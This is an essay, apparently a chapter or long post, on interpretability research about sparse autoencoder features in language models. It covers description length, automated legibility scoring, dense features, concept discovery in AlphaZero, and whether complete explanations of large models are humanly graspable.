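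In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Across layers, they found a pair of features that reconstruct most of the first PCA direction, which saves more bits than any other single direction, but they could not readily interpret these features.

For the weak direction, suppose a concept shifts GPT-2's activations along one direction by three times the typical error in that direction. A probe along that direction would rank a random example of the concept above a random non-example 98% of the time. People know what the direction means because they chose the concept first. But the shift makes up about 1.2% of the squared error, well below the 3.3% break-even point for a feature active on one token in 1,000.

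A neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text makes a description neither shorter nor more readable. Its value is one entry in the bit map, so sending it unchanged saves no space.

### Understanding features one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement to their bit count, which they call independent additivity. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the contributions of the active features, and e(z) is the explanation of z, then

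e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

In one example, the explanation of "big blue bouncy ball" is just the explanations of the four words put together. If explanations didn't combine this way, a person would also have to learn how features interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, before counting larger groups.

Compression alone doesn't lead to independent additivity, because a joint code is shorter whenever features are correlated. Requiring independent additivity limits the sender to codes that people can read piece by piece, and these codes take extra bits.

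Sometimes the extra bits don't even make the code more readable. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features with nearly opposite directions to cover both ends of one axis. Sun and colleagues found that most features active on more than 30% of tokens belong to such pairs. If exactly one feature in a pair is active on every token, and each is active half of the time, reporting them separately takes two bits per token. One bit is enough to specify the end of the axis. A person would presumably also find one axis easier to understand than two features.

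According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, any SAE with an ordinary linear decoder has independent additivity, because it adds up one vector per feature. This shows only that the vectors add up. In a footnote, they say that they treat the vectors themselves as explanations and that putting them into words takes a further step, but that step can fail.

Sun and colleagues describe pairs of features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B whose meaning seems to change with the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the activations towards one feature or the other, let the model continue the text, and used a second language model to judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the second model classified 2–5% of cases as unclear when the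 examples came from the same passage, but 53–80% when they came from other passages.

These directions may work like slots that hold the current topic, though the team can't rule out that they have a general meaning that is hard to state. If they are slots, nobody can tell what each one stands for without reading the rest of the text.

### Sparsity as a stand-in for both demands

People's ratings of features are expensive to collect, and an SAE can't be trained on them directly by gradient descent. Researchers therefore train for sparsity and hope that the features will be readable as a result. This hope is reasonable because when fewer features are active, the sender has fewer names and strengths to transmit, and a reader has fewer things to keep in mind.

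But sparsity can fail as a measure of either description length or readability. Splitting two independent features into three lowers L0 but lengthens the description, as in the earlier example of features A and B. The lookup table of 128-token passages is as sparse as possible, but reading one entry would not help a person understand any other passage.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, explain the problem by distinguishing three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation uses, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. L0 measures parsimony, so it counts a complicated entity the same as a simple one. They say that switching from parsimony to conciseness solves three problems for SAEs: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of dictionary size and the lack of a unique explanation.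 The last claim is too strong, because which of two dictionaries gives the shorter description can depend on the precision of the strengths.

### How researchers score legibility

An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers use language models to describe them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, do this in three steps:

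1. Run the network on 10 million tokens and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a language model and test how well it predicts the feature's behaviour on other passages.

There are several ways to carry out the test.

| Method | What the scoring model has to do |
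|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength on every token |
| Detection | Pick out the passages in which the feature is active |
| Fuzzing | Pick out the passages in which the right tokens are marked |
| Surprisal | Predict the passage itself, with the help of the description |
| Intervention | Guess the description from text the network wrote while researchers altered the feature |

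Surprisal scoring measures a description's legibility in bits. It compares how well a language model predicts a passage when given the real description and when given a fixed substitute, and the difference is the number of bits the description saves. A readable description is therefore also a form of compression, but for a reader who already knows English and much else. Surprisal scores agreed least with the other methods, and Paulo and colleagues think the set-up needs improvement.

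Published scores can be high without showing much, since SAEs with nearly random directions and SAEs trained on random networks can also score well.

The choice of examples also affects the descriptions. If the language model gets only the passages where the feature is strongest, its description tends to be precise but too narrow. If it gets passages from the whole range of strengths, the description can become too broad to mean anything. Passages of 32 tokens may also be too short for features that depend on longer stretches of text. Other features are rarely active. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active.

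A good score is also less impressive when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, and its description classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones correctly. On a test with equal numbers of each, the description scores 0.9. But on ordinary text, only about one in 1,100 of the passages it picks out would activate the feature. A receiver who already had the text would need only 17% fewer bits to learn where the feature is active if they also had the description. With 99% accuracy on both kinds of passage, the reduction would be 44%.

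Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, while guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced test. Intervention scoring can find such features. However, an intervention strong enough to make the network always produce the same words is trivial to describe, so the team compares only interventions of equal strength.

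A description that predicts where a feature is active may still be of little use for controlling the network. Peng and colleagues discuss an evaluation in which researchers tried to make a model write about a given concept. Increasing the feature that best predicted the concept worked less well than asking the model to include the concept.

### Features that are active much of the time

Sun and colleagues call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features look like failures of a method designed to find sparse ones, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. Description length gives less reason to remove them. In the GPT-2 example, reporting a feature that is active on 30% of tokens takes about 9.9 bits each time it is active, including 7 for its strength. Before counting the bits for its direction, the feature breaks even if it removes about 1.8%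 of the squared error. That is little more than half the share needed for a feature active on one token in 1,000.

To find out whether dense features are artifacts of training, the team took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the part of activation space its dense features span. They zeroed the activations in that part and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the part spanned by an equal number of sparser features, dense features still appeared. This is good evidence that something in the activations causes the dense features. It doesn't show that each feature's direction is right, because an SAE could cover the same part of the space with other directions.

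Many dense features turned out to have roles that can be named. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Others affect which letter the next token starts with. One of these is active on 16% of tokens, and of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 start with R.

Another group, about 40% of the dense features at layer 25, seemed meaningless at first. These features are active in no obvious pattern, and their directions have almost no direct effect on the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The tokens they do promote are mostly odd ones that rarely appeared in training. Yet the activity of one pair closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair's direction made the model more certain.

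Before computing the scores, the network divides the activation vector by its overall size. A large value along a direction that hardly affects the scores therefore shrinks the vector's other components and brings the scores closer together. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, for example, the entropy of the prediction is about 0.13 bits, and halving both scores raises it to 0.53. When the team kept the scaling fixed, removing the direction had much less effect, as expected if the direction acts mainly through the scaling.

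So the pair can be described in one short sentence as making the model less certain. A language model given only passages where these features were active would probably not have produced this description. A low score can therefore mean that researchers looked for the meaning in the wrong place. But other features in the same group had little effect on uncertainty, and the team explained fewer than half of all dense features. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

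### Chess concepts without words

People may also be able to learn a concept that nobody can describe well. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many close matches between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

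Their concepts are directions in AlphaZero's activations, which they found without an SAE. For a given position, they searched for a direction along which the activations were higher throughout AlphaZero's preferred line of play than in inferior lines. They then applied two filters. First, an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept had to be able to learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the direction had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which ruled out 27.1% of the rest.

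Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a verbal description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

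Together, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47% on the puzzles. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough to justify sacrificing White's queen later. On this concept, one grandmaster improved from none of four puzzles to two of four. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept in words but warn that their description may not fully capture it.

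Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The published average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Given these counts, though, the standard error should be at least about 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would help distinguish between these explanations. The team presents the study only as a proof of concept.

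If the result holds up, an expert can understand a direction before anyone has a good description of it. Automated scores would not detect this, because they test only descriptions in words. The study doesn't show that the concepts shorten a description of AlphaZero's activations, because nobody measured the description's length in bits.

Human concepts may fit some parts of a network better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

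### Whether a real feature has to be readable

Dennett holds that a pattern can be real though nobody has found it, and also that every pattern is a candidate for recognition. These views are compatible as long as the observer need not be human, and he allows that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that are invisible to us. Both the uncertainty pair and the chess concepts fit this view, since they were in the networks before any person recognised them. But if a program counts as an observer, requiring that a pattern be recognisable rules out almost no SAE features that pass the compression test, because the encoder already picks out every feature in the dictionary.

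Ayonrinde and Jaburi are concerned with what makes an explanation good. They start from a case in which two teams explained how a model performs the same task, and the explanations seemed valid but contradicted each other. To choose between explanations, they propose a list of virtues, including accuracy, simplicity, testable predictions, success on new data, and the ability to explain many observations together. An explanation should also be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

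log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. With logarithms to base 2, this is the negative of the length of a two-part code. An explanation is therefore hard to vary if no small change to it would shorten the total description. Compression is already on the list, and the other virtues add to it. SAEs do well on accuracy and testable predictions, but poorly on unifying different observations and appealing to general laws. They are only moderately hard to vary, partly because some active features hardly affect the network's output and so can change freely.

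The list doesn't include weights for the virtues, so two explanations with different strengths could still tie. It covers legibility only as part of conciseness, which is defined as an explanation's length relative to background knowledge. "Queen sacrifice" is a short description for a chess player but a long one for somebody who first has to learn the rules.

Hewitt and colleagues propose changing readers' background knowledge by inventing words for machine concepts. They accept that existing words could probably describe any such concept, but only at length. A new word works like an entry in a codebook, because people learn the definition once and every later use is short. It may also prevent mistakes, such as assuming that a feature called "living rooms" responds to the French phrase too, which the feature that Kantamneni and colleagues tested did not. But people can have a name for a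 concept without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues cite the chess study as showing that people can learn alien concepts, which is a stronger conclusion than the study's own.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without arguing for it, that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism, and think interpretability can succeed only if it is true. Futrell and Mahowald quote researchers who doubt it. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that no explanation of a terabyte-sized model could be short enough for people to grasp, and Geoffrey Hinton argued that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

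A rough calculation suggests that the doubters are right about complete explanations. Someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for 40 years would read about 1.4 billion words. Even at a generous 10 bits per word, a terabyte holds more than 500 times as much information.

The individual features are more manageable. A catalogue describing 131,072 features in 20 words each would take less than four weeks of full-time reading. But reading it is enough only if each feature can be understood on its own. If their meanings depend on one another, there are about 8.6 billion pairs to consider. Features that seem to change meaning with the text therefore support the doubters more than the model's size does.

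Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists have already found compact theories of language, which is very complicated, and that researchers use the same concepts to explain what language models do. This shows that useful explanations of a manageable size exist for some of a model's behaviour, but not that they exist for most of it. Futrell and Mahowald also note that the models' representations don't always generalise as people's do.
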